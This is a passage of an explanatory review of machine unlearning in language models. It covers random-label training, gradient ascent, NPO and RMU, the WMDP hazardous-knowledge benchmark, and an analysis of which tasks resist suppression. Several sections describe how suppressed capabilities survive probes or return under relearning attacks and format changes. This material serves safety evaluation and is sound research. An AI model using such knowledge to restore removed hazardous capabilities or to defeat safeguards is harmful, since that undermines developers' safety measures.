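# Which language-model capabilities resist suppression by fine-tuning

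## What does it mean to suppress a capability by fine-tuning?

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set most of them in pretraining, when they run a huge amount of text, largely from the web, through the model and adjust the weights to make each actual next token slightly more probable. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to add something, such as a conversational manner or better performance at a task.

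Developers also use fine-tuning to remove capabilities. Privacy was an early motive. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, cite the chatbot Iruda, which drew a lawsuit in 2021 after it gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. A publisher may want a model to stop reciting a novel. A laboratory about to publish a model's weights may want the model to be useless to someone building a pathogen. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted text would settle many of these cases, but it would mean paying for the whole original training run again, and a short fine-tuning run costs far less.

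Here, a capability is what a model can do on a class of inputs when prompted or lightly trained to do it, whether or not it does so by default. For example, a model that declines to write attack code but writes it once the user rewords the request still has the capability. Unlearning is any training or editing meant to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge or a chosen capability, even if the result falls well short of that aim. It uses a forget set of examples of what the model should lose, and usually a retain set of examples of what it should keep. A capability is suppressed when the model no longer shows it in its answers, regardless of what remains inside the model. It is removed when it is also about as hard for the model to regain as it would be for a model that never had it to learn.

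Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would use "unlearning" more strictly, only for methods that guarantee a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without an exactly specified part of the training set. They argue that lowering the probability of certain answers, scrambling a model's internal state and teaching it to refuse are different goals that need different names. They have a point, because papers sometimes state the strict goal and then test something much weaker. But the strict definition suits deletion requests better than capabilities, because nobody can list every document that contributed to a model's skill at debugging. A developer worried about bomb-making also has to decide where dangerous chemistry begins, which Yoon and colleagues themselves note is a matter of policy.

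### Four kinds of ability

The simplest thing a developer might want a model to lose is a single fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Connected world knowledge is larger and less clearly bounded. Anyone who knows what happens when a glass drops onto a stone floor also knows that the floor won't break, that there will be shards, and that a barefoot person should stand still. Classification means sorting inputs into a few categories, such as deciding whether "Maria sold Tom her car" implies "Tom now owns a car". A model can often do this with a rough heuristic, such as checking how much the two sentences overlap. A learned procedure, such as long multiplication or debugging a program, is a series of steps in which each uses the result of the one before.

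The boundaries of what to suppress are unclear, because even a single fact is related to others. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that is meant to lose the fact about Paris should also stop asserting that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

A single benchmark question can draw on all four kinds of capability, which further blurs the borders between them. For example, a multiple-choice question might give the heat absorbed by a two-kilogram block of ice and ask how much ice is left. Answering it takes a fact (the heat needed to melt a kilogram), some world knowledge (warmed ice turns to water), a procedure (a division, then a subtraction) and a classification (which of the four options matches). If a model starts to get such questions wrong, it may have lost any one of these, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

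The same caution applies to the most common test in this field, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Experts removed any question that was itself sensitive. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Some of the cybersecurity questions concern well-known intrusion tools such as Metasploit. Picking the right statement about such a tool is different from carrying out an intrusion with it, which is one reason to treat WMDP only as a proxy.

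### The main training methods

Ordinary training lowers the loss, $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the desired answer, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to $y$ given $x$. The loss is small when this probability is high.

**Random labels.** This method keeps the ordinary loss and spoils the answers:

$$\min_\theta\; -\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x),\qquad \tilde y \text{ drawn at random from the answer options}$$

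With two options, the average loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of one half, so the training pulls it towards guessing. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, applied the method to 21 multiple-choice tasks, cut down to two options each. They first fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on the correct answers, then on random ones, which they redrew on every pass through the data. Two measures record the result:

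$$\text{forget gap} = A_{\text{after}} - \tfrac12, \qquad \text{forget ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{tuned}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{tuned}} - \tfrac12}$$

Here $A_{\text{tuned}}$ is accuracy after the fine-tuning on correct answers, and $A_{\text{after}}$ is accuracy after the fine-tuning on random ones. If chance is 50%, a model that falls from 90% to 70% has a forget gap of 20 percentage points and a forget ratio of 0.5, because it has lost half of its above-chance accuracy.

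A variant flips the labels so that $\tilde y$ is always the wrong option. Accuracy can then fall below chance, but a model that gets 90% of two-option questions wrong can still tell right answers from wrong ones, since reversing its answers gives a score of 90%.

**Gradient ascent.** Here the developer keeps the true answers and reverses the direction of training:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad (x,y)\in\text{forget set}$$

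Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the plus sign would be a minus in ordinary training. Jang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make models of up to 2.7 billion weights forget particular passages of text. They found little damage to the larger models, although trying to forget many passages at once did hurt. The method's weakness is that the loss has no upper limit, and an example the model has already forgotten keeps changing the weights about as much as before. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that models under gradient ascent deteriorated until they produced gibberish, and called this "catastrophic collapse".

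**Negative preference optimization (NPO).** Their remedy comes from preference training, which normally shows a model a preferred answer and a rejected one. NPO keeps only the rejected one:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The reference $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. NPO's gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2p_\theta^\beta/(p_\theta^\beta+p_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$. At the start the two models are identical, so the weight is 1 and NPO is the same as gradient ascent. With $\beta=1$, the weight is about 0.02 once the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, so the updates nearly stop. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters' distance from their starting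 point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU).** Li and colleagues introduced this method together with WMDP. It ignores the model's answers and acts on its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RMU}} = \underbrace{\lVert h_\theta(t_f) - c\,u\rVert^2}_{\text{forget text}} \;+\; \alpha\,\underbrace{\lVert h_\theta(t_r) - h_0(t_r)\rVert^2}_{\text{retain text}}$$

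The first term pushes the activation $h_\theta$ of each forget-text token $t_f$ at one chosen layer towards $c\,u$, a random vector fixed throughout training. Later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the hazardous text was about. The second term keeps the activation of each retain-text token $t_r$ at that layer near its value $h_0$ in the original model. Both terms are averages over tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Training updates the weights of only three layers.

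On Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still lists RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods, but its effects don't transfer reliably between models. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tested it on four models of similar size, using a score that combined hazardous knowledge lost with general knowledge kept. The score rose from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B and hardly changed on the other three. They also found that an objective built for hazardous knowledge cut toxic language by only 2–3%, while one designed for toxicity cut it by 6–24%. A method's success at suppressing one kind of ability is therefore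 weak evidence that it will suppress another.

### Three standards of success

The weakest standard for suppression is that the model fails on the examples in the forget set. For memorized text, Jang and colleagues count a passage as forgotten once the model reproduces it no better than it reproduces the average passage it never saw in training. This is a very weak standard for a capability, though it may be nearly sufficient for a phone number, because the forget set contains the number itself.

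A higher standard requires the model to fail on new examples of the same task, which is called generalization of forgetting. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas tested this with held-out questions and found that random-label training meets the standard on some tasks but falls far short on others. Li and colleagues also applied this standard with WMDP, because RMU trains on biology papers and GitHub documents and never on the benchmark's own questions. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and accuracy fell similarly on these and the public ones. Yoon and colleagues describe a case that a narrower test would miss. A developer trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission, and later has to undo it. The model might then fail on every problem in that collection but still solve other hard problems with the reasoning it learned there.

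The strictest standard requires that nobody can easily regain the ability. One test is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to see what information they still carry. Probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well after random-label training as before it, but scored only slightly above chance on models that had undergone RMU. Li and colleagues took the RMU result as a sign that the change was more than superficial, but conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". That concession matters because a linear probe detects only linearly encoded information, so the knowledge could survive in another form even when the probe scores poorly.

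Relearning is the better test. The evaluator fine-tunes the suppressed model on a few relevant examples and measures how much training restores the ability. Almost any model can learn almost anything with enough training, so the evaluator also needs to compare the result with that of a similar model that never had the ability. RMU looks weaker on this test. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), it moves activations mainly along the directions in which they already vary most, and further training easily reverses such changes. Methods designed to resist relearning do better but can still fail. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports one that consistently slowed recovery, although sufficiently strong retraining still restored part of the capability. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks methods on a similar scale, places most gradient-based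 ones at the lowest level, and treats true forgetting in large models as an unsolved problem.

An invented example shows how much the standards can differ. A company that sells a homework tutor wants its model to lose the ability to do long multiplication, so that pupils do the work themselves. Its engineers write 1,000 two-option multiplication problems and train the model on random answers to them. Accuracy on those problems drops from 96% to 50%, which is chance. But the model has learned to guess only on those problems and can still multiply. It gets 94% of 200 new problems right, and a probe on its activations identifies the correct product almost every time, even for the original 1,000. Twenty correctly worked examples restore the original accuracy, whereas a comparable model that had never learned to multiply would need many thousands.

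### Suppression and damage

A model's score on a forget set can also fall because the training has broken the model. SCRUB, one of the older methods that Li and colleagues compared with RMU, cut the biology score on WMDP from 63.7% to 43.8%, but it also cut the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 1.43. The model did badly on hazardous questions because it had become bad at most tasks.

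Whether an evaluation detects this depends on what it compares the model with. Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. TOFU measures how closely the model resembles one that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten. Under gradient ascent, the resemblance increased briefly, then fell as the output turned to gibberish, because a model never trained on those authors still writes coherent sentences. A simple count of wrong answers would have scored the gibberish as perfect forgetting. Adding some training on the retain set to NPO improved both the forgetting score and general performance, up to a point, probably because the model still wrote coherent sentences as it lost the facts.

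Damage close to the target is harder to judge. RMU left college biology and college computer science largely intact, but it greatly reduced scores on virology and computer security, including on introductory material that no one had meant to remove. The retain set was general encyclopedia text, so nothing in the training distinguished introductory virology from the dangerous part of the subject. Sometimes a different ability suffers instead. In the random-label experiments, models trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions correctly but began to guess when asked whether one sentence implies another. Some side effects are improvements. In one run by Jang and colleagues, forgetting a few passages raised a 1.3-billion-weight model's score on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, from 57.4% to 67.5%.

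Much of this depends on the choice of forget set, the texts a model is trained against. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop a model reproducing particular songs and books. Training against a forget set they chose with the evaluation in view nearly eliminated the targeted continuations, but even this set suppressed many others that nobody had asked to suppress, and it reduced general ability in some models.

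## Which abilities survive training on random answers?

In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues applied one unlearning method, training on random answers, to many different tasks, so differences in the outcome reflect the tasks and how the model handles them. Most unlearning studies instead try several methods on one kind of knowledge. The paper dates from September 2024 and appeared at COLM, a conference on language modelling. Its main experiments use the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, with two older models, GPT-J-6B and GPT-2, as checks. All three are far weaker than current models. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on newer ones, and Eric Zhang's May 2025 MIT master's thesis has the same title and abstract as the paper.

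### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues took standard benchmarks and cut every question down to two options, the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. (They mention 21 tasks, but their list and results table both have 19.) A question in the style of PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, might ask how to loosen a stuck jar lid and offer "hold the lid under hot water" and "hold the lid under a bright lamp". The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to the text of each option, averaged over its tokens, and counts the more probable option as the model's choice.

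The researchers trained the model on each task in two rounds, usually with 1,000 questions. In the first round, the model learned from the correct answers until it got 99% of the training questions right or had seen them all 100 times, and the researchers kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. The second round, on coin-toss answers, ran for 100 passes or until accuracy on the test questions fell below 50%. The researchers excluded test questions that also appeared in the training set, so the final score measures how far the forgetting extends to questions the model wasn't trained on. The models did learn to answer the training questions almost at random.

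Without the first round, a low final score could mean that the model had never understood the question format. The first round also supplies the baseline for the forget ratio, the share of above-chance accuracy that the model loses in the second round. A model that falls from 0.90 to 0.86 has a forget ratio of 0.04/0.40, or 0.10, and a model that falls from 0.90 to 0.50 has a ratio of 1. The forget gap, the final accuracy minus 0.50, can mislead on its own because it ignores the starting point. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that ends at 0.55. If it started at 0.95, it has lost nearly all of its above-chance accuracy (a ratio of 0.89), but if it started at 0.56, it has barely changed (0.17).

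Whether a task resists suppression depends partly on the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues point out that a large enough rate can make a model forget anything, so they chose 0.0001, a thirtieth of the rate in the first round, at which forgetting happened gradually over many passes. Tasks that resisted suppression at this fairly low rate might have been suppressed at a higher one, perhaps along with much else. Training settings matter for other methods too. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), combining gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set cut a Mistral model's score on the forget questions from 100% to zero. Doubling the weight on the retain set left that score at 12%.

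Accuracy is also a blunt measure of what random answers do to a model. Consider only the two options, and let $q$ be the share of their probability that the model gives to the right one. Averaged over coin tosses, the loss is

$$L(q) = -\tfrac12\log q-\tfrac12\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q=0.5$, where it equals 0.693. It is 1.204 at $q=0.9$ and 0.714 at $q=0.6$. A model that moves from 90:10 to 60:40 on every question therefore achieves 96% of the possible reduction in loss while still picking the right answer every time. This means a model can have high accuracy after the second round even if it has become much less confident, and training pushes it only weakly once the two options are nearly equally likely.

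### Which tasks yielded

The table below shows accuracy on unseen questions after the second round, where 0.50 is chance. The main experiment used 1,000 training questions per task, and the last column comes from a smaller version with 100. The table groups tasks by what the questions are about, so COPA is with the commonsense tasks, although Zhang and colleagues list it under language understanding.

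| Kind of ability | Task | What the model has to judge | Accuracy, 1,000 questions | Accuracy, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense and science | ARC Easy | School science questions | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| | CREAK | Whether a claim about a person, place or thing is true | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| | SciQ | Science exam questions | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| | PIQA | Everyday physical problems | 0.69 | 0.71 |
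| | ARC Challenge | Harder school science questions | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| | COPA | The likelier cause or effect of an event | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Reading a passage | PubMedQA | A research question, given a paper's abstract | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| | BoolQ | A yes-or-no question about a passage | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Entailment | WNLI | Whether a sentence implies a version with its pronoun filled in | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| | MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | 0.79 | 0.61 |
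| | RTE | The same, on news and Wikipedia text | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| | QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| | CB | Whether a short text implies a given clause | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Other judgements about sentences | MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| | ToxiGen | Whether a statement about a group is toxic | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| | WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 0.66 | 0.63 |
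| | CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| | WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Mathematics | MathQA | Mathematical word problems | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models trained on random answers tend to keep their ability to answer commonsense and science questions but tend to lose their ability to judge entailment and grammar. In the clearest cases, a model still got 86% of new ARC Easy questions right after up to 100 passes through science questions with random answers, while accuracy on RTE, QNLI, CB, CoLA and WiC dropped to chance.

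But there are many exceptions. ARC Challenge fell to 0.50, although it has the same format and subject as ARC Easy. BoolQ and COPA, one of the purest tests of commonsense in the table, fell to 0.50 too. MRPC, MultiNLI and ToxiGen stayed near 0.80, although they are classification tasks and MultiNLI even poses the same problem as RTE. Five of the ten tasks that ask for a judgement about sentences (the entailment group and the group below it) fell to chance, compared with two of the six commonsense and science tasks. That is a tendency at most, and too weak to predict with confidence how another task would turn out.

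Some of these numbers also need adjusting before they can count for or against the pattern. MRPC is less resistant than its score of 0.80 suggests, because chance is the wrong baseline for it. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of language tests that includes MRPC, reports that 68% of MRPC's sentence pairs are equivalent, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.68. Measured from there, the margin that survived is about 12 points instead of 30.

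WNLI's score is stranger. It was 0.97 in both versions of the experiment, the highest in the table, and Zhang and colleagues don't comment on it. Most systems did poorly on WNLI at first, and a year after its release *SuperGLUE* (2019), a harder successor to GLUE, put the best machine result at 90.4% and estimated human performance at about 96%. It would be surprising if a 7-billion-weight model reached 0.97 after training on WNLI's 634 examples, and more surprising if it kept that score after training on random answers. WSC, which is built from the same kind of pronoun puzzle, ended at 0.66. Wang and colleagues also warn that some sentences in WNLI's development set appear in the training examples with the opposite label, so a model that memorizes the training set gets those wrong. It is unclear whether this is related to the 0.97, but the score is too odd to serve as evidence that entailment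 can resist suppression.

The scores of exactly 0.50 are partly a result of the stopping rule. Training ended as soon as test accuracy fell below 50%, so the table can't show how much further a task would have fallen. The researchers also checked the test score repeatedly, which gave a task just above chance many opportunities to fall below 50% by luck. The standard error near chance is about 1.6 points with 1,000 test questions, and larger with fewer. This matters little for a task that started at 0.90, but it makes some borderline tasks look more thoroughly forgotten than they were. The high scores are more reliable because the stopping rule could not have produced them.

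### How much each task had to lose

Final accuracy is more informative when compared with the pretrained model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. On some tasks, accuracy barely moved from its fine-tuned level. On others, it fell but stayed above the pretrained level, so training on random answers only partly undid the first round of fine-tuning. The researchers compare this to hysteresis in physics, where a magnetized piece of iron stays partly magnetized after the field is gone. On a third set of tasks, accuracy dropped below the pretrained level, in some cases to chance.

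*Dynamic Low-Rank Sparse Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2025) includes scores for an unmodified Llama 2 of the same size, which allow a rough comparison. That model scored 0.781 on PIQA, which has two options to begin with, well above the 0.69 after training on random answers. If the score after the first round was 0.78 or higher, the forget ratio was at least 0.32. The model kept a useful amount of its ability on PIQA, but calling that ability "resistant" overstates the result.

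ARC questions normally have four options, so their scores need converting first. Suppose that whenever the right answer isn't the model's first choice, it is equally likely to be in any of the lower places. A score of $s$ with $k$ options then corresponds to a two-option accuracy of

$$A_2=\frac12\left(1+\frac{s-1/k}{1-1/k}\right)$$

Under this crude assumption, the untouched model's 76.4% on ARC Easy becomes about 0.84, and its 43.5% on ARC Challenge about 0.62. Accuracy on ARC Easy ended at 0.86, close to the pretrained model's level, so training on random answers removed at most what the first round had added. Accuracy on ARC Challenge fell to chance, but it may not have started far above it. The two benchmarks still differ, but the contrast is smaller than the final scores of 0.86 and 0.50 suggest.

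The same calculation makes MathQA, the only mathematical task, much less informative. The model was probably never good at it, so its final score of 0.56 is weak evidence that a learned procedure yields easily. *Layer-wise dynamic rank for compressing large language models* (2025) reports 27% on MathQA for both the first LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and the later LLaMA 3 with 8 billion. MathQA has five options, so guessing scores 20%, and 27% converts to a two-option accuracy of about 0.54. Llama 2 came between those two models and was weak at mathematics generally. Meta's report, *Llama 2* (2023), gives the 7-billion version's scores as 23.2% on AQuA-RAT, another five-option test of word problems, and 14.6% on GSM8K, which has school word problems where the model must produce the answer itself. If MathQA accuracy began the second round at, say, 0.58, it fell by only 0.02.

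The 19 tasks also don't show whether random answers would suppress a procedure such as arithmetic or debugging. The evaluator only compares the probabilities of two finished answers, so the model never works through a problem. A model might have a good method for long division and still do badly when it has to choose between two quotients without writing anything down. Testing a procedure requires tasks where the model carries out the steps.

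### Training on one task and testing on another

Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on random answers to each task in turn and tested it on the others. The drop in performance depends mostly on which task is tested, rather than on whether that task matches the one used in training. Performance on an easily suppressed task tends to fall whichever task supplies the random answers, while performance on a resistant task tends to change little.

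Training on random answers to science questions could damage entailment while leaving the ability to answer science questions intact. For many tasks, random answers to some other task did more damage than random answers to the task itself. The choice of training task had some influence, and the commonsense tasks generally did the most damage to other abilities, even though they were among the hardest to damage.

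For a developer, this is worse than training that has no effect, because it can damage other abilities. Suppose a company wants its model to stop answering chemistry questions and trains it on random answers to a few thousand of them. If chemistry behaves like ARC Easy, the model will still be able to answer chemistry questions, but it may lose the ability to check whether a summary follows from a document. An evaluation limited to chemistry would show that the training failed but would not detect that loss.

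It is unclear how much of this damage comes from the random answers. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether, in the cross-task runs, the model had first learned the tested task from correct answers. If it had only learned the science task, it might have been poor at the entailment format all along, and scoring below a model tuned for entailment would not mean it had forgotten anything. They also don't report a matching grid for correct answers, which would show how much training on one task harms another even when the answers are right.

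A later experiment on reviews suggests that such a control could matter. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) fine-tuned a model on Amazon reviews with either correct or deliberately wrong labels, then tested it on other material. Accuracy on film reviews was 48.65% after correct labels and 48.80% after wrong ones. On GSM8K it was 3.34% and 4.02%. The wrong labels made almost no difference to the other tasks, so any harm or benefit there came from training on reviews at all. The study used only one training set, and its labels were wrong instead of random, so it can't show what happened in the 19-task grid.

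Ordinary fine-tuning produces comparable regularities. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) examined which earlier examples a model forgets as it learns new tasks. Let $F_{ij}$ be the amount by which learning task $j$ damages example $i$. The study found that simple, low-rank patterns dominate this table of numbers. The simplest such pattern would be

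$$F_{ij}\approx a_i\,b_j$$

where $a_i$ is how fragile the example is and $b_j$ how disruptive the new task is, with no term for any special connection between the two. The cross-task grid looks roughly like a case in which fragility varies a great deal and disruptiveness much less. The researchers could use such patterns to predict which examples a new task would damage, and then reduced the damage by giving those examples more weight when they mixed old material back into training. The side effects of suppression might be predictable in the same way, though nobody seems to have tried this with random answers.

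Other methods target at least some abilities more precisely. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) describes two methods that need no further training and tests them on suppressing one language at a time. The first shifts the values of individual neurons. It worked cleanly for English, Spanish and Hindi, but suppressing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also damaged at least one other language. The second detects inputs that call on the unwanted skill and makes the model abstain. It damaged the other languages much less, and both methods lowered scores on the MMLU exam benchmark by less than 5%. Collateral damage therefore depends on the method as well as the ability. However, abstaining does not remove the skill, because the model must still recognize German to refuse it.

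### Flipped answers, smaller models and fewer examples

Random answers stop pushing once the model finds both options equally probable, so a stubborn task might only reflect a weak method. To test this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with flipped labels, which always reward the wrong option. The loss then keeps falling as the model moves past indifference, and the 60:40 model described earlier would still be under strong pressure to change its choices. Since a perfectly reversed model would score one minus its fine-tuned accuracy, they adjusted the forget ratio:

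$$\text{flipped forget ratio}=\frac{A_{\text{tuned}}-A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{tuned}}-(1-A_{\text{tuned}})}$$

A fall from 0.90 to 0.86 now gives a ratio of 0.05, and a ratio of 1 requires a fall to 0.10. The same tasks resisted as before. This check is the most informative because it rules out the possibility that those tasks resisted only because random answers left a slight preference for the truth in place.

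The pattern also held broadly in GPT-J-6B, which is slightly weaker than Llama 2, and in GPT-2, which has 124 million weights and is 98% smaller, so the results are unlikely to come from a peculiarity of Llama 2. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than it looks, though, because the forget ratio divides by the accuracy a model has to lose, and a weak model has little. If fine-tuning brings a model only to 0.55, a two-point drop produces a ratio of 0.4, and a drop that small could easily be noise. All three models are also weaker than Llama 2's successors, so these results don't show whether the same abilities would resist suppression in a model that is much better at all of them.

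The check on the number of examples is the least convincing. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 questions per task instead of 1,000 and judged the level of forgetting to be similar, though they acknowledge that some tasks showed less of it. Across the 19 tasks, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.73, or 0.62 without the odd WNLI result. But eight tasks fell to 0.50 with 1,000 questions, and none did with 100. BoolQ differs most. It ended at 0.77 after 100 questions, about the same as the 77.7% that Llama 2 scores without this training, and at 0.50 after 1,000. Based on the smaller version alone, BoolQ would have seemed one of the most resistant tasks. QNLI scored 0.71 with 100 questions and 0.50 with 1,000, while ARC Challenge scored 0.66 and 0.50. MultiNLI went the other way, from 0.61 with 100 questions to 0.79 with 1,000, and there is no obvious reason why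 more random answers should suppress it less.

The eight tasks that reached chance with 1,000 questions had averaged 0.63 with 100. The other eleven averaged 0.74 with 100 questions and 0.75 with 1,000. Sorting the tasks by their final score exaggerates the difference somewhat. More data thus seems to lower scores to chance on tasks where they were already falling and to have no effect on the rest, which supports a weaker version of what Zhang and colleagues claim. A shortage of examples doesn't explain why ARC Easy resists suppression, but the number of examples may well determine whether BoolQ does.

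The result could also be due to the amount of training rather than the number of questions. The model processed three questions at a time, so 100 passes through 100 questions take about 3,400 updates, while 100 passes through 1,000 questions take about 33,000. Accuracy on BoolQ might have fallen to chance with 100 questions if the researchers had trained for longer. They don't report a run with 100 questions and ten times as many passes, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

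All of these checks use the same question format in training and testing, so they don't show whether successful suppression extends to other formats. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on the same knowledge presented in different formats and found that the results depended heavily on the format. Methods that train a model to refuse did best on plain questions and answers, which resembled their training examples, and worst on the format least like them. Suppression on the entailment tasks that fell to 0.50 could also depend on the format. A model that guesses when choosing between two labels for a pair of sentences might still notice that a conclusion doesn't follow when a user asks it to check an argument.

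## Why did some tasks yield and others resist?

Zhang and colleagues looked for a property of the tasks that would explain why fine-tuning on random answers suppressed some and barely affected others. They tried task difficulty, the model's confidence and the variety of the questions, but none of these explains much.

### Difficulty, confidence and breadth

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relation between a task's difficulty, measured by accuracy after fine-tuning on correct answers, and its forget ratio. For example, ARC Easy resisted forgetting, while the harder ARC Challenge fell to chance. But ARC Challenge probably had much less accuracy to lose, so BoolQ and PIQA make a cleaner comparison. Llama 2 scores about 78% on each without any of this training, so difficulty can't explain why they responded differently. After training on 100 questions with random answers, PIQA had lost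 more accuracy than BoolQ, but after 1,000, only BoolQ had fallen to chance.

Confidence looked like a more promising predictor. Before training on random answers, Zhang and colleagues measured confidence as $q$, the right answer's share of the two options' combined probability. They reasoned that overcoming a strong preference might take a larger change in the weights. Tasks with low confidence tended to yield more, but the paper is inconsistent about how strong the relation is. It calls confidence a weak predictor in the abstract and "partially predictive" in the body, then lists it in the conclusion among the factors that are not predictive. With 19 tasks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so a modest relation could easily be noise.

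There is also a mathematical reason to expect a weak relation. Suppose only the two options matter, and let $z=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ be the model's preference for the right answer in log-odds, which is zero when the model is indifferent. The slope of the expected loss under random answers is

$$\frac{dL}{dz}=q-\tfrac12$$

A model at $q=0.9$ must lose a preference of 2.20, more than five times the 0.41 of a model at $q=0.6$. But its slope is also four times as steep (0.4 against 0.1), so its preference falls faster at first. Confidence therefore slows forgetting only slightly, unless something else about confident tasks also slows it.

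For breadth, Zhang and colleagues took the model's hidden state $h_i$ (its activations at one layer) at the last token of each question $i$ and calculated the total variance across the $n$ questions of a task:

$$V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. (The paper gives the layer as the second from last in one place and the fifth from last in another.) Models tend to represent similar texts in similar ways, so a low $V$ should mean a narrow task. Fine-tuning suppressed capabilities more on tasks with low variance. Variance is the only predictor that Zhang and colleagues endorse in both their abstract and their conclusion, and it can be computed without correct answers. But they describe the relation only as "somewhat predictive", and the variance may not measure breadth. If every input uses the same template, a task could have a low variance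 even when its subject matter is diverse.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. If ARC Easy's breadth protects it from suppression, then fine-tuning a model on random answers to questions about magnets alone should make it guess on new questions about magnets. Zhang and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

### Near-indifference can look like resistance

A model can still pick the right answer every time after training on random answers has made it nearly indifferent. When it gives the right answer a probability of $q=0.55$, its expected loss is about 0.698, close to the minimum of 0.693, and further training is poor at removing the remaining preference. In units of the step size, each right answer in the training data raises the log-odds of the right answer by 0.45, and each wrong one lowers them by 0.55. The average change is a decrease of only 0.05, which is small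 compared with the noise. A task that seems to resist might therefore be one on which the model is nearly indifferent but keeps a slight, reliable preference for the right answer.

The flipped-label experiment largely addresses this worry, because the same tasks resisted even when training always rewarded the wrong answer. A slight preference could still make some individual scores too high. Checking that would require the model's probabilities on unseen questions as well as its accuracy.

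### One change or many?

The form of the answers might matter more than the subject. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and what follows is a conjecture checked against their table. In an entailment task the model always chooses between the same few words, such as "true" and "false". Its preference on question $i$ is then roughly

$$z_i = w\cdot h_i$$

where $w$ is the same for every question and describes how the final layers turn a hidden state into a leaning towards the right or the wrong word. If training wipes out the part of $w$ that responds to entailment, the model becomes indifferent on all entailment questions, including ones it has never seen. A question about a stuck jar lid is different because its two answers are unique to it. Indifference between hot water and a bright lamp needs its own change, with no obvious consequence for a question about magnets.

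A single shift in a model's internal states can hide many facts. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, with no answers in common. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's set. Recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered once the model had learned the new facts, and later eroded slowly, although A never reappeared in training. During the collapse, the internal states for all of A's facts moved in the same direction, towards the region of the vocabulary that held the new answers. Subtracting this common shift from the model's output scores eliminated the collapse.

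They found something similar in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion weights. When they removed the strongest single direction from each weight update, most of the old facts returned, whereas removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

Their simplified model of the process also suggests why variance might predict forgetting. It represents each input as

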